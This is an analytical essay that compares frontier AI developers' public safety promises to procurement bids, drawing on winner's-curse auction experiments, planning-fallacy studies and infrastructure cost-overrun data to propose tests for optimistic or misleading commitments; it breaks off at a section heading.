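# Competitive pressure and optimistic safety promises by frontier AI developers

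## How a safety promise resembles a bid, and how to test it for optimism

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies sell their models and also warn that such models could do severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. So they make safety promises, which here means any public statements that they will do, fund, finish or refrain from something for the sake of safety.

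Many of these promises are in safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will assess and limit the most severe risks of their models. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

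Firms that bid for public contracts promise to build a bridge or a computer system for a stated sum by a stated date. The work tends to cost more and take longer than the winning bid promised, and scholars disagree about why. Some blame honest optimism, others blame deliberate understatement, and a third group points out that a buyer who picks the lowest bid will often pick the one that most underestimates the cost. If AI developers win staff, customers or official goodwill by promising safety, their promises could fall short for the same reasons.

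### What a safety promise can win

The most direct account of safety as a selling point comes from the head of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined the company because they knew it for some responsible practice, X. When such candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He calls this the "Race to the Top", in contrast to a race to the bottom in which commercial rivalry erodes safety. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had described Anthropic's aim as "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

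This is one executive's flattering recollection, and Amodei does not say which practices or rivals he has in mind. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, objects that similar frameworks at rival developers do not prove that Anthropic raised their standards, since shared pressure from regulators could explain the similarity equally well. The Seoul agreement is consistent with that objection. Who copied whom hardly matters for the comparison with bidding, but it does matter that Amodei is describing practices, which a candidate can in principle check, while a promise concerns the future. Still, Anthropic's chief executive believes that a reputation for safety wins recruits from rivals, and he acts on that belief, which is enough to give a company a reason to promise generously.

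Governments are also an audience for safety promises. At the White House on September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If Basu is right, this administration is unlikely to punish a company for promising too much. Investors are probably an audience too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public.

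A safety promise resembles a bid because the developer benefits from it before anyone can check whether it was kept. A recruit chooses an employer within weeks but finds out over years whether the employer kept its word. A government extends its goodwill at the signing, before any audit. The developer also knows far more than its audience about its models, its budget and how hard the promised work will be. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) lists such unequal information among the conditions that make deception more likely when one party acts for another, along with diverging interests, different time horizons and blurred accountability. Most of these conditions apply fairly easily to AI.

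### Four types of promise

Safety promises differ in what they commit a developer to, and so in how they can fail. Four types cover most of them.

- A resource pledge is a promise of money, staff or computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, has one: Anthropic will "resource and complete" ambitious research projects on security.
- A dated goal has a stated result and a target date. In February 2026 Anthropic undertook to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of breaking its own safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bounty programme. It lists the goal as complete on October 6, 2026, in *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of such targets.
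- An if-then commitment is a promise to add safeguards, or to pause, if a model reaches a stated capability. Meta's framework has a blunt example. If a model reaches the company's critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development".
- A disclosure pledge is a promise to publish something. Anthropic has promised a Risk Report, an account of the dangers of its current models and its defences against them, every three to six months.

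Each of these promises contains a forecast. The forecast in a dated goal is explicit, because someone had to estimate how long the work would take. A resource pledge assumes that the money or computers will still be available when the time comes, and that product teams won't want them more. The forecast in an if-then commitment is the easiest to miss. The developer assumes that its safeguards will be ready before the dangerous capability arrives, or that it will be able to wait until they are. Eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's review had conditions for halting development and nine had conditions for halting deployment, so many developers have made this forecast. Disclosure pledges leave the least room for optimism, because writing a report is far easier than securing a data centre against a foreign state, and anyone can see whether the report came out.

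### Three explanations and a tactic

Optimism bias produces sincere estimates that are too favourable. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this explanation "delusion" and trace it to what psychologists call the inside view. Planners concentrate on the case in front of them, imagine how it will go, and neglect how similar cases went. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite an experiment in which psychology students gave "realistic" predictions of when they would finish their honours theses. Seventy per cent overran, and the average thesis took 55 days, 22 more than its author had predicted, even though the students made their estimates towards the end of the year, when most of the uncertainty had presumably been resolved.

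Strategic misrepresentation, the "deception" explanation, means knowingly giving an overly favourable estimate in order to win. Flyvbjerg (2022), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, treats it as lying by definition. He proposes that it accounts for most of the error in big projects with high strategic stakes, while honest bias accounts for most of the error in small projects that top managers ignore. Flyvbjerg (2018), in his *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, describes optimism bias as self-deception.

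The winner's curse works differently, because it does not require the typical bidder to be biased. Bazerman and Samuelson, in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, define it as a successful buyer finding that he has paid too much for something of uncertain value. In procurement the lowest offer wins, so the job tends to go to the firm that has underestimated the cost the most. Even if the firms' estimates are right on average, the winner's will still tend to be too low. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, distinguishes between a winner that loses money and one that only does worse than it expected. He adds that neither would happen if every bidder were fully rational, because each would allow in advance for the fact that a winning estimate is probably too optimistic.

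Lowballing is a form of strategic misrepresentation in which a bidder offers less than it expects the work to cost, hoping to renegotiate after winning the award or to escape the loss some other way. Its official name in US federal purchasing rules is "buying-in". FAR's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026) covers recovering the money by raising the contract amount after the award, for example through unnecessary change orders, or by charging inflated prices on follow-on contracts. The equivalent for a developer would be to promise a costly safeguard while privately expecting to soften the promise before paying for it.

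These explanations can all apply to the same promise. An executive can be sincerely hopeful about a date, move it a few months earlier for the press release, and then attract attention because it is the boldest in the industry.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A bid contains a price, and subtracting it from the final cost gives the bid's error in dollars. Safety promises contain no price, and apart from the dated goals, they often have no other number to compare with the result. Their scope isn't fixed either. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that crosses its High capability threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before release. OpenAI decides what is sufficient, which makes the promise easier to keep.

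A safety promise also has no buyer with a contract to enforce. Recruits, customers and officials hear the promise, but they usually can't sue over it. The White House accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. California's Senate Bill 53 is a partial exception because it requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though they still write the framework themselves.

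A developer can also change its safety promise alone, whereas changing a building contract takes the agreement of both parties. All twelve frameworks in METR's review provide for their own revision. Anthropic's had gone through nine numbered versions by July 2026, one of which dropped a commitment to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's board must still approve changes after consulting an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken its safety goals merely because it cannot meet them, but it describes those goals as "not hard commitments".

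These differences have opposite effects. With no penalty for failure, overpromising is less risky than it is in construction, so deception should be more tempting. Computer-game companies also make promises without a contract, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that these companies keep announcing release dates that they then miss, even though they release games often enough to know better. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this to "cheap talk" intended to prevent sales of competing games. The winner's curse, however, should be weaker among AI developers than among builders, because several developers can win at once and one that promises little does not lose everything. Thaler's harsher version of the curse, in which the winner loses money, barely applies to a promise that its maker can drop, which leaves only the milder version, in which the winner is disappointed.

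### Five tests

The first test is whether errors run mostly in one direction. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, reasoned that honest errors should scatter around zero, with some projects coming in under budget and others over. In their data on finished projects, costs had been underestimated far more often than overestimated, and they took this as evidence against honest technical error. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that the inference fails. Even if every forecast is unbiased, projects approved because they look best on paper will disappoint on average, since favourable forecasting errors helped many of them win approval. Eliasson and Fosgerau do not deny that deception happens, but they argue that a lopsided record cannot prove it. If safety promises mostly prove too optimistic, that would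 be consistent with optimism bias, strategic misrepresentation or this selection effect, known as the winner's curse. An even scatter would count against all three. A fair test requires a full list of promises, including those that developers kept early, like Anthropic's goal of breaking its own safeguards.

A more informative test is whether the errors grow with competition. Optimism bias occurs even without rivals, as in a student working alone on a thesis, so errors that stay the same size as competition increases would suggest delusion, while errors that grow would suggest the winner's curse or strategic misrepresentation. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's model, stricter selection leads to larger average disappointment. A bidder who lies to win also has more reason to lie when winning is harder, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues give this as one reason why rail projects, which compete directly for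 grants, have a worse record than roads. A flat result is hard to interpret, though, because experienced bidders may correct for the winner's curse. *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse* (Hong and Shum, 2002) studied procurement auctions in New Jersey and found that in a large subset of them the median cost to the state rose as competition intensified, as one would expect if firms bid more cautiously against more rivals. With AI, competition has intensified while the models themselves have changed, so it will be hard to separate the effects of the two.

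The timing of revisions is another test. A developer that knowingly overpromises benefits from the promise until it has to do the work, and then has every reason to change it. Revisions that cluster just before that point, and that nearly always make the promise less demanding, would therefore favour strategic misrepresentation. An honest optimist should admit trouble as it appears and more often finish late than drop the work. The winner's curse predicts disappointment soon after the award, once the winner looks closely at what it has taken on. I would not rely on this test alone, since a sincere developer also learns how demanding a promise is when it has to keep it. Some revisions are improvements, because a safeguard that looked essential in 2023 may turn out to protect against the wrong thing, and keeping the promise would then waste effort that could have gone into something better.

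Another test is whether errors shrink with feedback. People who face similar problems often, and quickly learn how their forecasts turned out, should become less deluded. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who get prompt, unambiguous results and have no reason to lie. Errors that shrink with experience would therefore suggest optimism bias, while errors that persist despite plenty of clear feedback would suggest strategic misrepresentation, as with the game companies, or a selection effect that keeps rewarding the rosiest forecast. Developers get much more feedback on some promises than on others. A company that publishes a risk report every few months gets regular practice, but it may cross a dangerous capability threshold only a handful of times, and the evidence on whether its safeguards were adequate could be unclear for years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect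 the largest errors where poor learning and bad incentives coincide. Much of AI safety seems to fit that description, but they developed the scheme with tunnels and railways in mind, and it gives a reason to look for large errors without showing that any exist.

Only the last test, what insiders knew when they made the promise, bears directly on lying. If a developer's staff privately thought a date impossible and the company announced it anyway, that is strategic misrepresentation. If they believed in it, the explanation is optimism bias or the winner's curse, and telling those apart requires looking at the developers that promised less. If forecasts were too optimistic across the whole industry, that suggests a shared bias; if only the boldest company's were, the winner's curse is the better guess. Evidence of what insiders believed is scarce because people who have misled the public seldom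 admit it. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl knew of one researcher, Martin Wachs, who had got planners to talk. In case after case, planners told him they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors, though his sample was small and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. For AI developers, the equivalents would be internal documents, testimony and the accounts of former staff. Weaker evidence is easier to get from Anthropic, which publishes how confident it is in many of its dated goals, such as "moderate confidence" for the goal of breaking its own safeguards. Outsiders can compare those statements with the results, but a company can also tailor its published confidence to an audience.

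## Why the winning bid tends to be too optimistic, in theory and in the laboratory

Suppose a job will cost 100 and five firms estimate the cost before bidding. Their estimates are independent and normally distributed around the true cost, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds fall between 80 and 120. Each firm's estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the five averages only about 76.7. With two firms the lower estimate averages 88.7, and with ten the lowest averages 69.2. A larger group is more likely to include a very low estimate, even if its firms are no worse at estimating.

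Among five firms, the lowest estimate falls below the true cost 31 times out of 32, because it is too high only if all five estimates are too high. If each firm adds 10 to its estimate as profit, the winning bid averages 86.7 against a true cost of 100, so the winner loses an average of 13.3 on a job it expected to earn 10 from.

### How a rational bidder corrects

Before bidding, a careful firm works out what the job probably costs if its own estimate is the lowest. The lowest of five estimates is 23.3 too low on average, so a firm that estimates 80 and knows nothing else about the cost should treat 103.3 as its break-even price. It then adds a profit margin, which must be smaller the more rivals it has.

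If all the firms reason this way, the correction is 20*m* and the margin is 20*v*/*m*, where −*m* is the average of the lowest error and *v* is its variance, with errors measured in standard deviations. For five firms, *m* is 1.163 and *v* is 0.448, so the correction is 23.3 and the margin is 7.7.

| Bidders | Average lowest estimate | Correction needed to break even | Average winning bid if everyone corrects |
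|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.7 | 11.3 | 124.2 |
| 5 | 76.7 | 23.3 | 107.7 |
| 10 | 69.2 | 30.8 | 104.5 |

With more bidders, the price falls toward the true cost, but no firm loses money on average. The total that a firm adds to its own estimate changes little (35.4 with two bidders, 31.0 with five, 35.3 with ten) because the correction grows while the margin shrinks. A naive firm considers only the shrinking margin, so it cuts its price when it faces more rivals, even though it then has more reason to be cautious.

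*In search of the winner's curse* (Cox and Isaac, 1984) concludes that if winners regularly lose money, bidders must be failing to make the correction.

### Five developers and a safety standard

Suppose the five firms are AI developers, each estimating what it would cost to protect its models from theft by a foreign intelligence service, and the true cost is $100 million for each. The developer with the lowest estimate, $76.7 million on average, has the least reason to hesitate, so it promises the most protection or the earliest date, and recruits and officials take notice. The work then costs it about 30 per cent more than it expected. The other four estimates average $105.8 million, so the average across all five matches the true cost, but an observer who followed only the boldest promise would conclude that AI developers in general are far too optimistic.

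These figures depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI. The shortfall is proportional to the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation from 20 to 40 would lower the average of the lowest of five estimates to 53.5. Estimates for a standard that nobody has yet met could easily vary that much. But if the standard deviation is 20 and the two boldest developers share the rewards equally, their estimates average 83.4, and if all five benefit equally from their promises, the selection effect disappears.

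Developers also read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If three-quarters of the variance in their estimates comes from an error that all five share, the lowest estimate averages 88.4. The shared error can still make the whole industry's estimates too high or too low.

A low estimate isn't always a mistake. One developer may own better-protected data centres than another and so be able to do the work for less. Economists call an auction "common-value" when the job would cost every bidder the same and "private-value" when each bidder has its own cost and knows it. The winner's curse arises only from the common part of the cost, and most real auctions have both a common and a private part.

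### Do bidders make the correction?

The idea of the winner's curse came from the oil industry. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, claimed that oil companies had earned poor returns on offshore leases year after year because winning bidders ignored the fact that winning meant their estimates were probably too high. Many economists were sceptical. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) explains that an oil company might have wanted to spread such a story so that its rivals would bid less. Later researchers did find negative average profits on early leases with seven or more bidders, but the companies might have expected fewer rivals. These records could not settle the argument, so economists turned to experiments.

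Most of the experiments used auctions in which people buy something of uncertain value, so the highest bid wins. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and paper clips to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. So a group can be too pessimistic on average and still produce a winner who is too optimistic. But a few extreme bids strongly influenced the result, and the students got no feedback between auctions.

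Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, let bidders learn from repeated auctions. The experimenters drew the value of an item at random and gave each bidder a private estimate within a known distance of it. The highest bidder earned the value minus the bid, and any loss came out of a starting balance. After every auction, the bidders saw all the bids, all the estimates and the true value. All of them had already taken part in at least one such session.

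In groups of three or four, these bidders made an average profit of $4.32 per auction, against $7.48 for fully rational bidders. In groups of six or seven, the same people lost an average of 54 cents per auction, while fully rational bidders would have made $4.82. They had learned to cope with a few rivals, but they bid higher when they faced more, although in theory they should have bid more cautiously. Complete beginners did far worse. In one set of sessions in Kagel and Levin's survey, 40 per cent of them went bankrupt.

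*A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (Dyer, Kagel and Levin, 1989) reports the experiment closest to public procurement. Bidders competed to supply an item, and the lowest bid won. The cost was between $50 and $250, and each bidder received an estimate that could be off by up to $6, $12 or $24, depending on the round. When errors are spread evenly over such a range, the correction for winning is (*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1) of the largest possible error, where *N* is the number of bidders. That is 60 per cent with four bidders and 75 per cent with seven.

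Dyer and colleagues ran three sessions with economics students and one with executives from local construction companies, who averaged more than twenty years in the industry. In auctions with four bidders, the students lost an average of 37 cents per auction and the executives lost $1.01. Rational bidders would have made more than $5 in both cases. About two-thirds of the winning bids in each group were too low to break even on average. When the number of bidders rose to seven, the executives raised their bids a little, but not enough, and their losses grew.

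There were only five executives, and their average loss over 24 auctions was too small to distinguish from zero, so the experiment cannot show that professionals are worse than students. It does show that long experience of real bidding did not protect these five in an unfamiliar setting. Dyer and colleagues asked the executives and others in the industry how such bidders stay in business, and concluded that they rely on rules of thumb tied to the details of their own market, which were useless in the laboratory. Real bids also vary partly because bidders' costs differ. One executive, after hearing the instructions, asked what his overhead was supposed to be. Renegotiation and change orders also reduce some losses, though everyone the researchers interviewed knew of projects that had lost a lot of money.

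Dyer and colleagues inferred that the winner's curse should be strongest when a market is new, when its participants change often, or when they take part too rarely to learn. The market for AI safety promises is new, and no company has had twenty years to develop rules of thumb for how long it takes to make a model safe.

Both experiments also tested what happens when bidders receive outside information. For the executives, the researchers announced the highest cost estimate anyone in the group had received. Among rational bidders, this should have lowered the winning bid by $1.60, because better information reduces the risk each bidder must allow for, but the winning bid rose by $2.91. In Kagel and Levin's large groups, announcing the lowest value estimate should have raised the price, but the price fell. Both results make sense if the likely winner had been too optimistic and the announcement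 partly corrected the error. If developers are prone to the same error, publishing the highest credible estimate of a safeguard's cost might make their promises more modest.

In 1991, Hansen and Lott offered a rival explanation for the reckless bidding. Participants could not lose more than their starting balance, so someone with almost nothing left might rationally gamble, because the experimenter would bear most of the loss. Kagel and Levin replied that nearly all of their bidders had always had enough money to make such a gamble unprofitable. In another experiment, Lind and Plott made participants agree to work off any losses by photocopying and running errands for the department, and they still found the winner's curse. Limited losses do not seem to explain the laboratory results, but they are a serious problem outside the laboratory.

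### Bidding low with little to lose

In a simple example, a job will cost either 60 or 140 with equal probability, so it costs 100 on average. Every bidder knows these odds but learns the true cost only after winning. A firm that must finish the job needs a price of at least 100 to break even on average. A firm with only 10 to lose can walk away if the cost turns out to be 140. If it bids 70, it makes 10 when the cost is low and loses 10 when the cost is high, so it breaks even on average while undercutting the first firm by 30. In general, a firm with *L* to lose can bid as low as 60 + *L*, until *L* reaches 40 and walking away no longer saves it money. A firm with nothing to lose can bid 60, as if the low cost were certain.

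In this example every firm knows that the job costs 100 on average. The weak firm bids 70 because someone else will bear the rest of the loss. A buyer who takes the bid as an estimate of the cost is misled, which makes this a form of deliberate lowballing.

*Auctions and Contract Enforcement* (Spulber, 1990) was among the first papers to analyse the problem. According to the summary in *The Value of Information in Auctions with Default Risk* (Lamping, 2007), it found that if the penalty for default is low enough, all bidders bid as if the best case were certain and default in every other case. Later theorists let the penalty vary between bidders and found that the firms with the smallest penalties bid most aggressively and were most likely to default. A better-designed auction may not prevent this. *Limited liability and mechanism design in procurement* (Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk, 2012) assumes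 that the buyer cannot perfectly observe how sound each firm's finances are, and finds that financially weaker contractors are then more likely to win under any award rule that gives firms no reason to misstate their finances.

*Common value auctions with default*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, used an experiment to test the effect of letting bidders default. Participants bid more aggressively when they could default. In theory, allowing default could sometimes benefit the auctioneer too by raising bids, but in the experiment the auctioneer always did better without it.

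The version of the theory closest to AI concerns harm to outsiders. Ganuza and Gomez (2014) consider a project that might cause an accident, where the winning firm can reduce the risk by spending money on precautions. The threat of a lawsuit gives the firm a reason to spend it, but a court cannot collect more than the firm owns. Firms with little money therefore have less reason to budget for precautions, so they bid lower and tend to win the contract. They call this the "liability curse". A developer whose model caused a catastrophe would be in a similar position, because the damage could far exceed the company's value.

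Lamping's own model has the opposite result. It assumes that firms default by bad luck, for instance because a supplier fails, and that every firm faces the same penalty. A reliable firm then expects to pay the penalty less often, so it can make the better offer, and even a tiny penalty is enough for it to win. The results differ because Spulber's analysis treats default as a choice. Lamping's model better fits a developer that can't keep a safety promise because a research problem proves too hard, while Spulber's better fits one that breaks its promise to keep the money or computing power for its products.

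A developer mostly stands to lose its reputation. A company that recruits people through its reputation for safety could lose a great deal by breaking a promise, while one with no such reputation has little to lose. The theory would then predict that the least trusted developers make the most reckless promises. Their audience may give those promises less weight because it distrusts them, but a government buyer that must accept the lowest price usually can't do the same with bids. The theory also explains the appeal of performance bonds, which increase *L* because contractors forfeit them if they fail to deliver.

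### Bidding low in order to bargain later

A firm can also bid low because it expects to raise the price after it has won, though it is not obvious why the buyer would agree. *Procurement Auctions with Renegotiation and Wealth Constraints* (Chang, Salmon and Saral, 2013) studies an auction with four sellers whose costs are partly common to all and partly their own. The winner learns the true common cost and may then ask for a new price, which the buyer can accept or refuse. If every seller is rich enough to absorb a loss, the buyer should always refuse, because the seller will finish the job anyway. Sellers can foresee this, so the chance to renegotiate does not change their bids or the final price.

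The outcome changes when some sellers are too poor to bear any loss. In this model, a seller that defaults pays a penalty of 50, which is more than it would have lost by finishing the job, so without renegotiation a poor seller has good reason to bid cautiously. With renegotiation, its poverty becomes an advantage, because the buyer knows that the seller will abandon the job at the original price. Finding a replacement would cost the buyer another 25, so it has a reason to pay the seller more. The poor sellers should therefore win with very low bids and then bargain the price up.

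When Chang and colleagues ran the auction in a laboratory, people behaved much as the theory had predicted. Sellers who could credibly threaten to default won more often when renegotiation was possible, and they used the threat to get higher prices. Renegotiation rarely helped with the problem it is supposed to solve, that honest sellers sometimes misjudge their costs. In a later experiment, *The adverse effects of renegotiation in procurement auctions with endogenous liability* (Chang, 2019) found that sellers bid and bargained more aggressively when they could set up a spin-off company. They may have seen the spin-off as a way to limit their liability.

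Theorists disagree about whether the prospect of renegotiation leads to lower bids. Lamping cites a 1995 argument by Harstad and Rothkopf that bidders may hold back in the first round if they think they can get the contract on better terms later. Herweg and Schwarz argue in *Optimal Cost Overruns* (2017) that overruns can result from the best procedure open to a buyer who awards contracts on price alone and cannot credibly refuse to renegotiate, so a price that rises after the award doesn't prove that the seller outwitted the buyer.

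A developer needs no such leverage, because it can usually rewrite its safety promise alone. But the people who relied on the promise are in much the same position as the buyer. A government agency that has built its systems around one company's models, or an engineer whose shares in the company have not yet vested, would lose something by leaving when the company weakens the promise. If the company knows this when it makes the promise, it has less reason to be careful about what it promises.

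### Sincere forecasts that still run late

These bidders all have rivals, but the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late, appears even without competition. The students with the late theses took part in the first of five studies in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). Besides their best guess, the 37 students predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible. These worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, but the work took an average of 55.5, and fewer than half of the students finished by their worst-case date. The forecasts were still somewhat informative, since students who predicted longer times did take longer.

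The students' optimism does not seem to have been an attempt to impress the researchers. Buehler and colleagues asked another 104 students about everyday tasks that they meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They told some of the students that the study was about the accuracy of predictions, which should have discouraged boasting, but this made no difference. Academic tasks took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8. The students had been 74 per cent sure of finishing these tasks on time, but they finished only 37 per cent of them on time.

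In the next study, people thought aloud while making a forecast. About 71 per cent of their thoughts were about their plans for the task and how it would go, 7 per cent were about their own past experience, and 3 per cent were about problems that might arise. They tended to blame temporary circumstances for their own past delays, more than they did for a friend's. This helps explain why people can remember being late many times and still expect to be on time.

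Buehler and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and recorded when each student finished. Students who received no special instructions predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Recalling similar assignments beforehand did not help much. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and describe how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

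Their individual forecasts were no more accurate, though. Some were now too pessimistic, which balanced the ones that were still too optimistic. The result suggests that reference class forecasting, in which planners predict a project's outcome from the record of similar finished projects, can remove bias from the average forecast, but does not help planners predict a particular project more accurately.

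In the last study, other students predicted when the participants who had received no special instructions would finish. They expected 8.5 days, which was too pessimistic by about as much as the participants had been too optimistic. An outside critic who predicts that a developer will miss its target may therefore be wrong too, though Buehler and colleagues did not expect observers always to be too pessimistic.

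Among the students whose academic work had an external deadline, 81 per cent met it, but only 39 per cent finished by the time they had predicted. If companies behave in the same way, they should be more likely to meet a date that a regulator enforces than one they chose themselves. But companies, like students, can often meet a deadline by lowering the quality of their work.

### When persuading others changes what people believe

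The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more effectively, since someone who believes a false claim shows none of the signs of lying. His theory makes it difficult to separate sincere errors from deliberate ones, which until now could be kept apart. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested the theory in *Deception and Self-Deception*.

In the main experiment, 288 people in Munich took an intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers then told half of them that they could earn €15 later by convincing other participants, who played employers, that they had done well. Before any of these meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of having finished in the top two of their group. They could win €3 for this estimate, and answering honestly gave them the best chance of winning. The researchers stressed that nobody else would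 see the answers.

Half of the participants were in the top two by construction, so accurate beliefs would have averaged about 50 per cent. People who did not know about the meetings put their chance of being in the top two at 57.8 per cent on average, while those who expected to persuade someone put it at 62.0 per cent. The difference is modest and only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if one unusually pessimistic person in the comparison group is excluded. A follow-up with 400 people makes it more credible, with averages of 54.4 and 60.8 per cent.

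The inflated beliefs also helped candidates persuade employers. The researchers gave each candidate a hint about their result that was wrong a quarter of the time, which made some people more confident than others for no good reason. Each candidate then met four employers and told each one, in a single sentence, their chance of being in the top two. For every percentage point of extra private confidence, the employers' assessment rose by about a third of a point. Part of the effect remained after the researchers controlled for the number the candidate stated, so the employers were apparently responding to manner as well as words.

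Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) obtained similar results in a separate experiment and found one way the inflation comes about. People who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their performance. When they could seek information about how they had done, they searched in ways likely to bring good news. Their greater confidence then made them more persuasive.

Such beliefs don't fit neatly under either delusion or deception. These participants seem to have believed their own estimates, so they were not lying. But they were also responding to an incentive, because their optimism depended on whether they had someone to convince, which ordinary optimism bias would not.

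For AI developers, this weakens two of the tests for telling the explanations apart. Errors that grow with competition need not come from lying or the winner's curse, since sincere beliefs may also become more optimistic when persuasion is more valuable. Evidence of what insiders thought would also be less conclusive. A private message in which an executive expresses full confidence in a safety target would be good evidence that the executive did not lie about it, but it would not show that the executive would have been equally confident with no recruits or investors to win over. Penalties for lying would also miss this kind of error, whereas a penalty for failing to deliver would discourage overconfidence.

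### From students to companies

None of these experiments shows how large the error is in any company's promises. Most of the participants were students playing for between a few dollars and about a hundred, while a developer's commitment may involve billions. Higher stakes could make the error smaller or larger, because they justify more care over a forecast but also make persuasion more valuable. The Munich participants stood to gain five times as much by convincing an employer as by judging themselves correctly, and nobody knows what the ratio is for an executive who is raising money or recruiting researchers.

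Laboratory auctions also give bidders unusually clear information. The participants knew how far wrong their estimates could be and how many rivals they had, and they learned the true value after each auction. Even so, they stopped losing money only after repeated sessions, and the most experienced of them still earned well below what they could have in theory. Companies have less clear information and far less practice, which suggests that they will learn more slowly. But unlike a student bidding alone, companies have lawyers and accountants to question their plans.

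Whether an organisation corrects its members' optimism depends on what its members want. Buehler and colleagues mention a 1970 study in which teams of professional engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul equipment in power stations. Kagel and Levin report a story from a geologist at a major oil company. When the bidding department started to bid below the geologists' valuations, as it should in theory, the company won very few leases. The geologists wanted to drill and couldn't without leases, so they raised their valuations.

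## What finished public projects show about error and lying

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* compares the cost that officials expected when they decided to build a transport project with the cost when it was finished. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl spent four years collecting these figures. They found figures for 343 projects and discarded 85, more than half of them because the figures dated from before construction was complete. The remaining 258 projects were in 20 countries, were finished between 1927 and 1998, and cost about $90 billion in total at 1995 prices.

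### How far out the estimates were

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl measured each overrun as a percentage of the estimate, after removing inflation, so a bridge budgeted at 100 that cost 130 overran by 30 per cent. Their estimate was the budget at the time of the decision to build. Where they couldn't find that budget, they used the nearest one available, usually a later one based on better information, which tends to make the overrun look smaller.

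| What was built | Average overrun | Spread (standard deviation) | Projects in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 | 167 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 | 33 |
| Railways | 44.7% | 38.4 | 58 |
| All projects | 27.6% | 38.7 | 258 |

Eighty-six per cent of the projects cost more than estimated, and the underestimates were larger than the overestimates. The average cost overrun was similar in Europe and North America, at 25.7 and 23.6 per cent. It was 64.6 per cent for sixteen rail projects elsewhere, mostly in developing countries.

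Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl claim that forecasters did not improve over 70 years. They knew the year of decision for 111 projects and the year of completion for 246, and neither had a statistically significant effect on the overrun. But the test was not very sensitive. Individual projects vary so much that, if the 111 projects are split into an earlier and a later half, the two averages would have to differ by about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. Forecasters could have cut their average error by a third without the test detecting it. With the 246 projects, the threshold is about 10 points. The data do rule out a dramatic improvement, and its absence over 70 years is still surprising.

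Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, reported that passenger numbers on 25 rail projects averaged 51.4 per cent below the forecast. On 183 roads, traffic averaged 9.5 per cent above the forecast, and forecasts were about as often too high as too low. A general tendency to optimism among transport planners should have affected the road forecasts too.

The 258 projects are not a random sample. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl included every project with usable data. They argue that this makes their averages too low, because managers with embarrassing overruns have a reason to withhold the figures, and they cite a group of Swedish roads, examined by the country's auditors, that had higher overruns than the other roads. But some of their data came from earlier research, including the book *Great Planning Disasters*, and researchers may be drawn to notorious failures,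 which could make the averages too high. It is better to start from a complete list of projects. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) does this, covering all the projects in Sweden's national investment plans between 2004 and 2022.

### From the figures to an accusation of lying

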